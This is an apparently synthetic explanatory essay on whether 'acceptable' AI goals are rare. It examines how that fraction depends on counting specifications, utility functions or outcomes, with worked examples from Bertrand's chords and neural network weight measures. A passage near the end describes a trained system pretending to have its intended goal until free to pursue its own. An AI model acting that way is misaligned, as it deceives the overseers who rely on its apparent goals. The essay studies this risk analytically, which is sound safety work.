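# How the share of goals that count as acceptable depends on how goals are represented

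## The claim that acceptable goals are rare, and what "fraction" means

A common argument about advanced AI starts from the claim that only a tiny fraction of all possible goals would be acceptable to humanity. On this argument, an AI whose makers did not precisely choose its goal will very probably have a bad one, and a sufficiently capable AI with a bad goal would be a disaster. The claim's best-known proponents are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit.

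Anyone who claims that only a tiny fraction of goals are acceptable should explain how to calculate that fraction, including what to count, which items are acceptable, and how much weight each item gets. Most statements of the claim omit this explanation.

### The claim in its proponents' words

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), the classic statement of this claim, Yudkowsky argues that any future "not shaped by a goal system with detailed reliable inheritance from human ..." will contain almost nothing of worth. His examples are minds that have nearly all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom finds a single best experience and replays it forever. Another wants the feelings people enjoy but does not care whether they correspond to anything, so it has a constant sense of discovery without discovering anything. A third lacks only a concern for subjective experience and makes real discoveries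 that nobody is there to enjoy, though Yudkowsky says he does not know whether such a mind is possible. He also grants that some omissions would do less damage than these.

Quantity comes up almost in passing. The "vast majority of possible expected utility maximizers", he writes, would explore only as much as is efficient and then repeat the best option they had found. (An expected utility maximizer is an agent that always takes the action with the best average result by its own scoring.)

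Yudkowsky and Soares presented the claim to general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In his review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), the economist Robin Hanson quotes their forecast that a mature AI's preferences would be "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however its makers trained it. In another passage, which Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu quote and criticize in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares make the claim explicitly about the number of goals. They argue that many possible goals could lead an AI to enjoy playing a friendly role, and that most of those goals do not produce even survivable results once the AI pursues them hard.

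In the book's online supplement, on a page titled *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that picks up a slight preference for "free people getting what they want" and devotes a billionth of the universe's resources to it. The AI might grant every wish, including someone's wish for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever. Or it might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them. Yudkowsky and Soares use these outcomes, which they do not predict, as evidence that an AI could care a little about people in a great many ways, very few of which turn out well. They call the right kind of caring a narrow target.

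MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) puts the claim perhaps most plainly, saying that "most possible goals" an artificial superintelligence could have would be very bad for us. In the same sentence, MIRI also counts states of the world instead of goals, and writes that most of the states such a system might try to bring about are incompatible with human life.

Critics mostly contest the step from a small fraction of acceptable goals to a forecast about which goals an AI will have. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, SE Gyges objects that developers do not draw minds at random. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common. This dispute assumes that such a fraction exists, but what "fraction" means here is less clear than it seems.

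### Rare, long to describe, and fragile

The passages above mix three claims. The first is rarity, that acceptable goals make up a small share of all goals. The second is length, that an acceptable goal takes many bits to write down because, according to Yudkowsky, many different things must be known to determine the answer. The third is fragility, that a small error in an otherwise good goal destroys most of the value. Yudkowsky has sometimes combined all three in the example of a 1,000-byte exact definition of worthwhile happiness, whose value falls rapidly as one begins to mutate it.

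The three can differ even in a toy case where a goal consists of twenty switches, each on or off. There are 2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576 such goals.

Acceptable goals can be fragile and still be common. Suppose a goal is acceptable when an even number of its switches are on. Exactly half of all goals are then acceptable, even though flipping any one switch makes an acceptable goal unacceptable.

Now suppose there is one ideal setting, and a goal is acceptable if it differs from the ideal in at most three switches. The number of acceptable goals is 1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 = 1,351, or about one in 776. These goals are rare, but a builder who aims at the ideal can get any three switches wrong and still end up with an acceptable goal. With 1,000 switches and up to 100 errors allowed, fewer than one goal in 10<sup>160</sup> is acceptable, even though the builder can get a tenth of the switches wrong.

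A rare goal can have a short description. If the only acceptable goal is "all switches off", it is one in a million and takes three words to describe. If a goal is acceptable whenever the first switch is on, half of all goals are acceptable, but fully describing nearly any one of them still takes about twenty bits. Rarity can be converted to bits only when the list of goals is finite and every entry has equal weight. Narrowing such a list to a set that holds 1/1,024 of it takes ten bits of information, and narrowing it to about a millionth takes twenty.

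In a note to the same supplement page, Yudkowsky and Soares themselves weaken the link between the length of human values and the difficulty of the task. They grant that nobody would have to list every human desire with its weight. An AI could in principle aim at whatever people are trying to achieve, and a description of that aim might be much shorter than a list of everything it includes. They still think current training methods are nowhere near able to instil that aim.

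People also sometimes substitute a weaker claim, the orthogonality thesis, for the claim that acceptable goals are rare. The thesis holds that agents of any level of intelligence can exist with almost any goal. One argument for it, in Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, is that in a space of minds a million bits wide, a statement of the form "some mind has property P" has 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> chances to be true. But one such mind is enough to make the statement true, so the share of minds with that property could be anything from almost none to almost all. In *Orthogonality*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the thesis does not bear on how easy or hard it is to create an AI with one goal or another, and that any method of growing AIs makes some preferences easier to instil.

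### Goals, outcomes and measures

Rarity, then, is the claim that needs a fraction, and the fraction needs some vocabulary.

An *outcome* is a way the world could turn out, described at some chosen level of detail. A coarse description might distinguish three outcomes: people flourish, people survive in a stagnant world, or nobody survives. A *utility function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. For example, it might give 10 to flourishing, 3 to stagnation and 0 to extinction. The sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. An agent with this utility function would choose a coin flip between flourishing and extinction, worth 5 on average, over guaranteed stagnation, worth 3.

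A *goal specification* is a written description of a goal, such as a program, a formula or a set of weights. Different specifications can describe the same goal, just as "a dozen" and "twelve" name the same number. *Goal space* is the set of all goals under consideration, given a definition of "goal". The *acceptable set* contains the goals that would lead to results above a stated standard if a capable agent pursued them.

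When the list of outcomes is finite, we can get a fraction by counting. Three outcomes can be ranked in six ways without ties. If a capable agent gets whatever it ranks first, and people flourish in only one of the outcomes, then two of the six rankings are acceptable by the standard that people flourish. If the standard is only that people survive, and they do so in two of the outcomes, four rankings are acceptable. Weighting the rankings equally is an assumption, as it is for the faces of a die that might be loaded, but its meaning is clear.

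Counting goals doesn't give a useful fraction when goals vary continuously. Consider an agent that cares about only two things, giving human welfare a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and paperclips the remaining 1 − *w*. Suppose the results are acceptable when *w* is at least 0.9. There are infinitely many acceptable values and infinitely many values in all. Pairing each *w* with 0.9 + *w*/10 gives every value between 0 and 1 its own partner between 0.9 and 1, so by counting, the acceptable set is as large as the full set.

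They differ in length, with the acceptable stretch a tenth as long as the full range. Length, area and volume are examples of *measures*, which are rules that give each region of a space a size. A *probability measure* gives the whole space size 1, so the size of a region can serve as a probability.

One usually describes a probability measure on a continuum by its *density*, a curve whose height shows how concentrated probability is around each point. The probability of a range is the area under the curve over that range. For the same agent, goals and standard, a flat curve over *w* gives the acceptable goals 10%. A curve that rises in proportion to *w* (the density 2*w*) gives them 1 − 0.9<sup>2</sup>, which is 19%. A curve that falls at the same rate, 2(1 − *w*), gives them 1%. Each of the three could serve as a *prior over goals*, a probability measure on goal space that somebody holds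 before seeing evidence about the particular agent.

No uniform distribution exists over an endless list of goals. Computer programs are finite strings of symbols, so one can list every goal that a program can express, with the shortest programs first and ties in alphabetical order. In a uniform distribution, every entry would have the same probability *p*, and the probabilities would have to add up to 1. If *p* is greater than zero, the total exceeds 1 after enough entries; at *p* = 1/1,000, this happens by entry 1,001. If *p* is zero, the total is zero.

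If we take the share of acceptable entries among the first thousand, then the first million, and see where it settles, the answer depends on the order of the list. Among the whole numbers in their usual order, the share of even numbers settles at one half. If we rearrange them so that two odd numbers come before each even one (1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6, ...), every number still appears exactly once, but the share of even numbers settles at one third. With nine odd numbers before each even one, it settles at one tenth. Anyone who wants a probability measure over all programs therefore has to favour some of them, and the usual choice is to favour the short ones.

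### Bertrand's chords

When asked how to weight the possibilities, people usually appeal to the *principle of indifference*, which assigns possibilities equal probability when nothing favours one over another. If we know only that a die has six faces, the principle gives each face a probability of one sixth. For a quantity that varies continuously, the natural extension is a flat density, which gives equal probability to equal lengths or areas.

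In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a problem that shows what the extension leaves open. It starts with an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on a circle. If we draw a chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, at random, what is the probability that it is longer than a side of the triangle?

If the circle has radius 1, each side of the triangle has length √3 and lies 1/2 from the centre. A chord at distance *d* from the centre has length 2√(1 − *d*<sup>2</sup>), so it is longer than a side exactly when *d* is less than 1/2. We therefore need the probability that the chord passes within 1/2 of the centre. Bertrand calculated this probability in three ways, each using the principle of indifference.

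The *random endpoints* method picks two points on the circle, with every position equally likely, and draws the chord between them. With the triangle turned so that one corner sits on the first point, its corners divide the circle into three equal arcs. The chord is longer than a side only if the second point falls on the arc opposite the first, so the probability is 1/3.

One way to choose a chord is to pick a point on any radius, with every distance from the centre equally likely, and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. The point's distance from the centre is *d*, and half of the radius lies within 1/2 of the centre, so the probability is 1/2.

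One way to choose a random chord is to choose its midpoint at random. Every point inside the circle except the centre is the midpoint of exactly one chord, so we can pick a point, with equal areas equally likely, and draw its chord. The chord is longer than a side if the point falls inside the concentric circle of radius 1/2. That circle has area π/4 and the whole circle has area π, so the probability is 1/4.

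None of the three calculations contains a mistake. Each even corresponds to something a person could do: spin a pointer twice at the centre of the circle, throw straws at it from far away, or cover it with molasses and mark where the first fly lands. Underneath, they are three different densities for the same quantity *d*. The probability that a chord passes within a distance *x* of the centre is (2/π) arcsin *x* for random endpoints, *x* for a random point on a radius, and *x*<sup>2</sup> for a random midpoint. Putting *x* = 1/2 gives back Bertrand's answers. Smaller values give something more relevant to goals:

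| Sampling method | What is equally likely | Within 1/2 of the centre | Within 1/10 | Within 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random endpoints | positions on the circle | 1/3 | 6.4% | about 1 in 1,571 |
| Random point on a radius | distances from the centre | 1/2 | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Random midpoint | areas inside the circle | 1/4 | 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Bertrand's own answers differ by at most a factor of two. For the narrowest target in the table, the methods differ by a factor of a thousand, and proponents of the rarity claim are talking about narrow targets. All three methods make that target improbable, but there are infinitely many other methods, and one that concentrated its chords near the centre would make the same target nearly certain.

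The phrase "at random" is therefore incomplete until somebody names a sampling method. Indifference cannot supply the method, because it applies only after somebody has decided which quantity to be indifferent about. (Some writers have argued that further requirements of symmetry single out one of the answers.)

The literature on AI risk has the same ambiguity as the random chord problem. Gyges quotes an older statement of the case that a superintelligence with a "randomly generated utility function" would do nothing worthwhile with the galaxy. One could generate a utility function by writing random symbols until they form a program, by drawing a random number for each outcome, or by setting the weights of a neural network at random. These methods need not agree. As Hanson reads Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, it holds that joyful or otherwise valuable states of mind are quite rare among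 possible minds, while to him such states seem likely to be common. Neither "rare" nor "common" comes with a measure, so it is hard to tell how far the two sides disagree about minds and how far they are assuming different ways of sampling them.

### What a claim about a fraction has to settle

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) treat a question of this type carefully in *No Easy Eutopia*. They want to know how hard it is to reach a very good future, and they define their fraction explicitly enough that readers can dispute each choice. They count the futures that humanity could achieve if it survives, weighting each by how likely it would be without any serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best one. A future passes if it has at least half the value of a "best feasible" future, which they place at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

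A claim about goals needs the same care, and there is more to specify. MIRI's sentence about "most possible goals" can serve as a test case.

The fraction of goals that are acceptable could be a fraction of programs, of utility functions, or of the outcomes that agents would bring about. Many programs can express the same utility function, and many utility functions can lead to the same outcome, so the fraction may differ depending on which of these is counted.

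Which goals count as acceptable depends on whether we rule out only outcomes that are "very bad for us" or also those that are "less than wonderful". Yudkowsky and Soares would regard it as a tragedy if humanity lived on happily in a corner of an otherwise ruined universe, but someone who asks only for survival would accept that outcome. The standard also depends on what the AI is for. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith argues that an AI's values have to be exactly right only if it pushes extremely hard towards long-term outcomes of its own. He thinks a system whose job is to follow instructions safely can have stranger motives and larger flaws.

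If goals vary continuously, a uniform distribution over them depends on the coordinates used to describe them, as it does for the chords in Bertrand's problem. The agent with two concerns can be described equally well by its weight *w* on human welfare or by the ratio of the two weights, *w*/(1 − *w*). Equal steps in *w* are not equal steps in the ratio, so a density that is flat in one is not flat in the other.

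Goals rank outcomes, and the list of outcomes can be more or less detailed. "Nobody survives" can be a single outcome or thousands, one for each thing that might cover the planet afterwards. A more detailed list allows more possible goals, and most of the additional ones concern differences between outcomes in which nobody survives.

The fraction also depends on how much weight each goal gets. Equal weights are possible for a finite list. For a continuum, they are defined only after someone chooses the coordinates, and for an infinite list of programs, they don't exist.

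## Deciding whether to count specifications, goals or outcomes

A written goal, or specification, expresses a utility function. An agent with that utility function chooses among its options, and its behaviour leads to an outcome. At each step, different inputs can give the same result, so there can be many more specifications than utility functions, and many more utility functions than outcomes.

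### From specification to outcome

Two programs can compute the same utility function with different code, for example if one doubles a number where the other adds it to itself. Neural networks allow even more duplicates. A network's specification is its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Swapping two of its internal units, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not what the network does.

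Different utility functions can also produce the same behaviour. The agent that gives 10 to flourishing, 3 to stagnation and 0 to extinction would make all the same choices, including choices between gambles, if we doubled each number and added 1, giving 21, 7 and 1.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogues overlaps of this kind for reward functions, which score each step an agent takes. One example, already well known, is potential shaping. It assigns a number Φ(*s*) to every situation *s* and adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the agent's reward whenever the agent moves from *s* to *s*′, where γ is a discount factor below 1 that shrinks rewards the later they come. Over a long run, what the agent gains on entering a situation cancels what it loses on leaving it, which leaves only −Φ of the starting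 situation, and that is the same whatever the agent does. Because Φ can be chosen in infinitely many ways, every reward function shares its best plans with infinitely many others.

Finally, different behaviour can lead to the same outcome, as when two couriers take different streets to the same door. If chance also affects the outcome, behaviour determines only the probability of each outcome. The examples below mostly ignore chance.

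### Sixteen specifications

If someone has a measure on one list, there is a standard way to carry it to the next. Suppose a map *f* sends each item in a set *X* to an item in a set *Y*, and μ is a measure on *X*. The new measure ν gives each part *B* of *Y* the size of everything that *f* sends there:

ν(*B*) = μ(*f*<sup>−1</sup>(*B*))

Mathematicians call ν the pushforward of μ, and the entry *pushforward measure* in nLab, an online mathematics reference, defines it this way. Equally weighted inputs give equally weighted results only if each result comes from the same number of inputs. With two dice, for example, the 36 pairs of faces are equally likely, but six of them add up to 7 and only one adds up to 2, so a total of 7 is six times as likely as a total of 2.

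Suppose a goal specification consists of four bits, so there are sixteen possible specifications. If the first two bits are 00, 01 or 10, they select one of three utility functions, and the last two bits make no difference. All three utility functions lead a capable agent to the same acceptable outcome. If the first two bits are 11, the last two select one of four other utility functions, each of which leads to a different bad outcome.

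| What we count | Total | Acceptable | Share with equal weights | Share carried forward from equally weighted specifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications | 16 | 12 | 75% | 75% |
| Utility functions | 7 | 3 | 43% | 75% |
| Outcomes | 5 | 1 | 20% | 75% |

Carrying a measure along the chain doesn't change the acceptable share in the last column, because a specification counts as acceptable exactly when it leads to the acceptable outcome. The share falls to 43% or 20% only if someone replaces that measure with equal weights on a new list.

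If the five outcomes get equal weight, the acceptable outcome's 20% is divided among twelve specifications, while each bad specification has 20% to itself. If the twelve share equally, each gets 1/60, so every bad specification is twelve times as probable as any good one. Some process that produces goals could favor bad specifications this much, but assuming so requires a reason.

Variety is also lost in going from specifications to outcomes. Entropy measures in bits how unpredictable a random draw is, and according to nLab, applying a function to the draw never increases it. A random specification has four bits of entropy, but the outcome it leads to has only about 1.3. Five equally likely outcomes would have 2.3.

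The example doesn't favour optimists. If the twelve specifications all led to human extinction and the other four each led to a different good future, then 25% of specifications but 80% of outcomes would be acceptable.

### How uneven the map can be

In real systems, some results can come from vastly more specifications than others. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) measures this in a small neural network that takes seven yes-or-no inputs and gives one yes-or-no answer. There are 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 possible combinations of inputs, and a function assigns an answer to each, so there are 2<sup>128</sup> functions, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>. The network can express almost all of them.

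The researchers sampled up to ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function came up. The frequencies closely followed a simple curve, on which the most common function comes up about once in 89 samples. If all functions had been equally likely, the researchers would almost certainly never have seen the same one twice. If the curve holds for even the rarest functions, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Changing the distribution of the random weights barely changed the curve.

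The common functions were simple. But as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) points out, the number of functions grows exponentially with their complexity, so a function picked uniformly at random from the full list would almost certainly be complicated. A typical function is therefore very different from the function of a typical network. These functions are tables of answers, and nobody has made the same measurement for goals. Still, if an AI's goal is somehow encoded in its weights, there is no reason to expect every goal to correspond to an equal share of the possible weights.

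Shares of weight space can also be extremely small. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated the probability that random weights fall in a region around a trained network where behaviour stays almost the same. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimate was about one in 10<sup>360,000,000</sup>. This is not the share of all specifications that behave like Pythia, because it leaves out distant weight settings that give the same behaviour. It is also not the share of acceptable specifications, because a network can behave quite differently from Pythia and still be acceptable.

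The size of a region of possible network weights depends on the measure used. In a network that reads images of digits, Scherlis and Belrose found that some pixels were blank in every test image, so the weights attached to them could take any value without affecting the results. This makes the region of weights that give the same results infinitely large by ordinary volume. They avoided this problem by measuring size with the distribution used to draw the network's initial weights, which has a total size of 1.

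### Complex values and simple futures

People who say that acceptable goals are rare often add that human values are complex. The reference entry *complexity of value* presents this as a claim about specifications, namely that the things we want AIs to want have no short description. It contrasts this with a world where a goal that captures everything of value is barely more complex than the goal of making diamonds, so building an AI that does the right thing might not be especially hard.

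In a 2010 post, "Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome", the computer engineer Wei Dai accepted that human values are complex but questioned the common assumption that an agent with values that complex would create an equally complex future. Dai imagined an alien with all the values of a typical human, plus a much stronger desire to fill the universe with "orgasmium", matter arranged purely for pleasure. While doing so remains infeasible, the alien is hard to tell from a normal person. If he passes his values on to a superintelligent AI, the future turns out rather simple, although his values are as complex as anyone's.

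Dai thought that humans might be in a similar position. Most of our desires may be easy to satisfy with the resources of a galaxy, so the future would be shaped mainly by the few that can always use more. Suppose an agent adds up ten values. Nine of them are worth 2 points each once they have one planet, and gain nothing from more. The tenth is worth 1 point for every planet devoted to it. With ten planets, the agent gives one to each value. With a billion, it gives one to each of the first nine values and the other 999,999,991 to the tenth.

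An AI with only the tenth value would devote all billion planets to that value. Under the agent's own full scoring, this outcome is worth 1,000,000,000 points out of a possible 1,000,000,009, so a much shorter specification loses only nine points. Dai pointed out that this depends on adding the ten scores together. If the agent multiplies them instead, a zero on any one makes the whole future worthless. He did not claim to know which of our values grow with resources, and he worried that people might use his post to defend a single grand moral principle.

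One commenter replied that the opposite mistake, inferring complex values from a complex outcome, is more common. The goal of having as many offspring as possible is easy to state, and it has led to immense diversity. Filling the universe with orgasmium would involve travelling between stars, mastering nuclear fusion and perhaps conquering other civilisations.

Another commenter answered with an argument about description length. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of something is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Suppose there is a finite set of possible outcomes. A program can go through them all, score each with the utility function and print the best. The program needs a description of the set, a description of the utility function and a fixed amount of code for the search, so:

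*K*(best outcome) ≤ *K*(set of options) + *K*(utility function) + constant

The set of all million-bit strings is easy to describe, but most of the strings in it have no description much shorter than a million bits. If the goal is to have as many 1s as possible, the best string can be described as "a million 1s".

The commenters then pointed out that a simple goal can have many best outcomes that are not simple. The equation sin *x* = 0 is short, but it has infinitely many solutions, most of which take a great many digits to write down. If the goal is an even number of 1s, half of the million-bit strings are tied for best, and nearly all of those have no short description. The bound covers only the best outcome that the search finds first, perhaps the string of all 0s. So a simple goal always has at least one simple best outcome, provided that the options are simple to describe, but a real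 agent may choose a different one.

The proviso also matters, because an agent can only choose among futures it can reach from where it is, so a description of its options has to include the stars and planets it starts with. The first commenter argued that a real civilisation spread across a galaxy would take a lot of information to describe, because the galaxy itself is large and contains a lot of information. That is compatible with the bound, since the goal can still be simple when the outcome is complex because of its surroundings.

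Much of the disagreement came from two meanings of "complex". The second commenter meant that something takes a lot of information to specify, while the first often meant that it is intricate or hard to make. The Mandelbrot set, an endlessly detailed shape that comes from a one-line formula, is complex only in the first commenter's sense. In *Measuring Complexity*, Nick Szabo describes a measure closer to that sense, *logical depth*, which is the amount of computation it takes to produce a pattern. He warns that logical depth is not the same as value. A commenter made a similar point about orgasmium, saying that the complexity people care about is mostly that of conscious minds and their societies, and that a universe full of elaborate pleasure machinery might have none of it.

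The length of a goal's specification therefore tells us little about the future it leads to, unless we also know the options.

### How options hide differences between goals

The alien behaves like a normal person only because he lacks the means to do what he most wants. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe the same effect among theories of wellbeing. One theory holds that a life goes well if it feels good, another that it goes well if people get what they want, and a third includes goods such as knowledge, friendship and beauty. Today all three recommend much the same things, including health, education and money. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect these recommendations to diverge once a civilisation can design new kinds of beings.

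In the table below, an agent with each theory as its goal scores five options. The numbers are invented.

| Option | Feeling good | Getting what one wants | Knowledge, friendship and beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cure a disease | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Fill the world with blissful beings that want little | 1,000 | 20 | 1 |
| Fill it with beings that get every wish but feel little | 30 | 1,000 | 1 |
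| Fill it with lives of friendship and discovery | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |

All three agents cure the disease if only the first two options are available, but they choose three different futures if all five are. Suppose a result is acceptable if it has at least half of the best available value according to the theory we hold. Then all three goals are acceptable when there are two options, but only one is when there are five, whichever theory we hold. Forethought explains this pattern by "low-hanging fruit", meaning that when there is little power to reshape the world, people with different views want the same first improvements.

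Making more outcomes available can raise or lower the share of goals that count as acceptable. If goals are equally weighted rankings of outcomes and an agent gets its favourite available outcome, the share of acceptable goals equals the share of available outcomes that are acceptable. With one acceptable outcome and one unacceptable outcome, that share is 50%. Adding three more acceptable outcomes raises it to 80%, and adding eight unacceptable ones to the original pair lowers it to 10%.

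A limited set of options also makes it hard to learn an agent's goal from its choices. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, study an experimenter who offers someone a series of choices between two alternatives. Any finite series fits many possible preferences, including complete indifference, because an indifferent person might pick anything. But as the number of choices grows, the preferences that fit can converge on the true one. The main condition is that whenever one alternative is at least as good as another, slight changes to the two can make the first strictly better. This rules out broad regions of indifference. The experimenter also has to offer choices across the full range of alternatives.

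Without that range, two goals can look identical and then lead to different choices in a new setting. Suppose a machine succeeds half the time, and an agent can either run it or take a sure reward of 0.4. One agent gets 1 if the machine succeeds and 0 if it fails, and another gets the reverse. Running the machine is worth 0.5 on average to both, so both run it. If someone repairs the machine so that it succeeds nine times in ten, running it is worth 0.9 to the first agent and 0.1 to the second, so the second now takes the sure reward.

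Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for a reward function learned in one environment and used in another, when the learning data determine only the average reward of each action. Where an action's chances of leading to each result differ between the two environments, the data do not limit the value the learned function gives that action in the new one. The proof requires rewards to depend on an action's result, as they do here.

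### Which list to count

Someone who has to write a goal down should count specifications, because their mistakes will be in the specification. Even then, weighting all specifications equally may not describe those mistakes well. In the four-bit example, a quarter of all specifications are bad. But if a writer starts from one of the twelve good ones, chosen at random, and gets one random bit wrong, the result is bad only one time in six. This is because a specification that starts with 00 stays good whichever bit changes, and one that starts with 01 or 10 becomes bad only if one particular bit of the four changes.

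For someone who knows only that an agent has a goal, it is natural to count utility functions, because the number of ways to write a goal is no evidence that the agent has it. That changes if they learn how the agent came about. If its program or weights were picked at random, they should put the measure on programs or weights and derive the measure on goals from it.

Outcomes are the right thing to count when judging futures, such as when estimating how much of what humanity could achieve would be any good. Giving every outcome equal weight is hard to justify, partly because the number of outcomes depends on how finely one divides them. Moorhouse and MacAskill instead weight futures by likelihood, so their measure already reflects the ways history might lead to each one.

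An argument is invalid if its premise counts one kind of thing, such as outcomes, and its conclusion counts another, such as specifications, with nothing to connect the two counts. In the four-bit example, four out of five outcomes are bad, but a randomly written specification is acceptable three times out of four. MIRI's sentence contains a claim about "most possible goals" and another about most states of the world. Both claims may be true, but neither implies the other.

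Inferring the share of acceptable outcomes from the share of acceptable specifications, or the reverse, requires a premise about how many specifications correspond to each outcome. Suppose that no outcome has more than *r* times as many specifications as any other. Then the odds that a specification is acceptable are between 1/*r* and *r* times the odds that an outcome is acceptable. In the four-bit example, *r* is 12. The odds are 1 to 4 for outcomes and 12 to 4 for specifications, so they differ by a factor of 12, the most this bound allows.

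Suppose that only one outcome in a million is acceptable. Showing that *r* is no more than a thousand would then be enough to conclude that at most about one specification in a thousand is acceptable. In the small network that Valle Pérez and colleagues studied, the corresponding ratio between the most common function and the rarest was about 10<sup>38</sup>.

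## Drawing the line around acceptable goals

In the examples so far, the set of acceptable goals was stipulated. Whether a real goal is acceptable depends on the standard for results (such as "no catastrophe" or "at least 90% of the best achievable value"), how hard the agent optimizes, and whether people can correct it. Changing any of these can move the acceptable share from zero to 100%, even if the list of goals and the measure stay the same.

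### Splitting one unit of resources

Suppose an agent divides one unit of resources between two goods, giving *a* to the first and *b* = 1 − *a* to the second. The true value of a split to people is √(*ab*), so a world that lacks either good is worthless to them. An even split is best, with a value of 1/2.

Suppose the agent maximizes *a*<sup>*w*</sup>*b*<sup>1−*w*</sup>, where *w* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the agent favours the first good. Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives *w*/*a* = (1 − *w*)/(1 − *a*), so the agent spends *w* on the first good. People then get a fraction 2√(*w*(1 − *w*)) of the best achievable value. This is at least 90% when *w* is between 0.282 and 0.718, which is about 44% of its range.

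Now suppose the agent maximizes *wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*. Each unit of resources adds *w* to this total if spent on *a* and 1 − *w* if spent on *b*, so the agent puts everything into the good with the larger weight, and people get nothing. The only possible exception is *w* = 1/2, where the agent is indifferent between all splits, but a single value of *w* adds nothing to the share of acceptable goals.

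If people instead value *a* + *b*, every split is equally good and no value of *w* does any harm.

| What people value | What the agent maximizes | Share of *w* that reaches 90% of the best value |
|---|---|---|
| √(*ab*) | *a*<sup>*w*</sup>*b*<sup>1−*w*</sup> | 44% |
| √(*ab*) | *wa* + (1 − *w*)*b* | 0% |
| *a* + *b* | either | 100% |

In the top row, the share also depends on the standard. If people require a fraction *q* of the best value, the acceptable share of *w* is √(1 − *q*<sup>2</sup>). This share is 87% if they require half of the best value, 14% if they require 99% and 4.5% if they require 99.9%. In the middle row, the share is zero for any standard that requires some value.

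### Missing noses

Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, questioned the usual view that human values are fragile in a 2019 post, "But exactly how complex and fragile?" She noticed that in the standard illustrations, such as those in *Value is Fragile*, somebody writes down human values but leaves out a whole component, such as boredom or consciousness. She compared this to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A machine learning system trained on many faces makes different errors, and its imperfect model of a face usually looks very much like a face. Grace guessed that learned values would likewise be much closer to the real ones than written values.

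Grace developed the comparison between human values and faces in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). A child drawing a face from memory may leave out the nose. But when Grace looked at faces from a website that generates them with machine learning, almost none were blatantly abnormal, though she once saw a person made of neon green goo. She concluded that Yudkowsky's examples show what happens when a component of value is set to zero, and that they imply little about smaller errors.

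The first agent in the resource example fits her distinction. Setting *w* to 1 deletes the second good from its goal and leaves people with nothing, while setting it to 0.6 only distorts the goal and still gives people 98% of the best value. A small error δ from the ideal *w* loses only about 2δ<sup>2</sup> of the best value, so halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter.

AI Impacts also gives a reason a learned goal might be far from the intended one. Training could accidentally produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended goal until it is free to pursue its own. Its own goal could be almost anything, because the training examples would no longer keep it close to the intended one. Grace's case for small errors therefore assumes that training does not produce such systems.

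### What counts as close

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, replied to the 2019 post that "close" has no meaning until someone chooses how to measure distance. A neural network's internal representation may put things far apart that seem alike to a person, or close together that seem very different. Human values might tolerate errors that are small by a human sense of similarity, which nobody knows how to write down, but be fragile to errors that are small by many mathematically simple measures.

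Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, answered that machine learning seems good at learning distances. Simple hand-written rules for vision or speech would also be fragile, yet learned systems handle those tasks well. Wentworth objected that a network can predict images accurately without grouping them as people do. Shah predicted that with richer data, including touch and interaction with objects, vision systems would learn roughly the human concept of a tree. Wentworth agreed about trees but did not expect the same for values.

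Shah was using the evidence to forecast what training would produce. Wentworth thought such a forecast was of little use for safety without a way to verify that a system's concepts matched ours, just as an engineer would not build a record-breaking bridge by extrapolating from smaller ones.

In the resource example, whether a goal counts as nearly right depends on how distance is measured. If the true value is √(*ab*) and the agent's goal is 0.51*a* + 0.49*b*, the two scores differ by less than 0.013 on every split that gives the first good between 40% and 60%. Someone who tested the agent's judgement only on these splits would think it had almost learned what people value. But an agent that maximizes this goal spends everything on the first good, which scores 0.51 on its goal and has a true value of zero.

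This could not happen if the two scores were close on every option. If they never differ by more than ε, the agent's goal scores the chosen option at most ε too high and the truly best option at most ε too low, so the choice is at most 2ε worse in true value than the best option. The dangerous goals are those that match true value on familiar options but depart from it on others.

Carlsmith describes a general version of this worry in "An even deeper atheism" (2024). A slightly wrong goal may correlate with true value over a limited range of options, but a powerful optimizer searches a much larger range, where the correlation can break down. The option that scores highest on the wrong goal should then be about as good, on average, as an option picked at random. Carlsmith does not consider the argument airtight, because it leaves open when and why the correlation breaks down. The outcome differs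 greatly between our two agents. A random split gives people 79% of the best value on average. The maximizer of 0.51*a* + 0.49*b* does far worse, while the maximizer of *a*<sup>0.6</sup>*b*<sup>0.4</sup> does better.

### Learned concepts under pressure

Developments in machine learning since 2019 have supported Shah's forecast for images. They provide less evidence about what happens when a powerful system searches for the option that scores highest on a learned concept.

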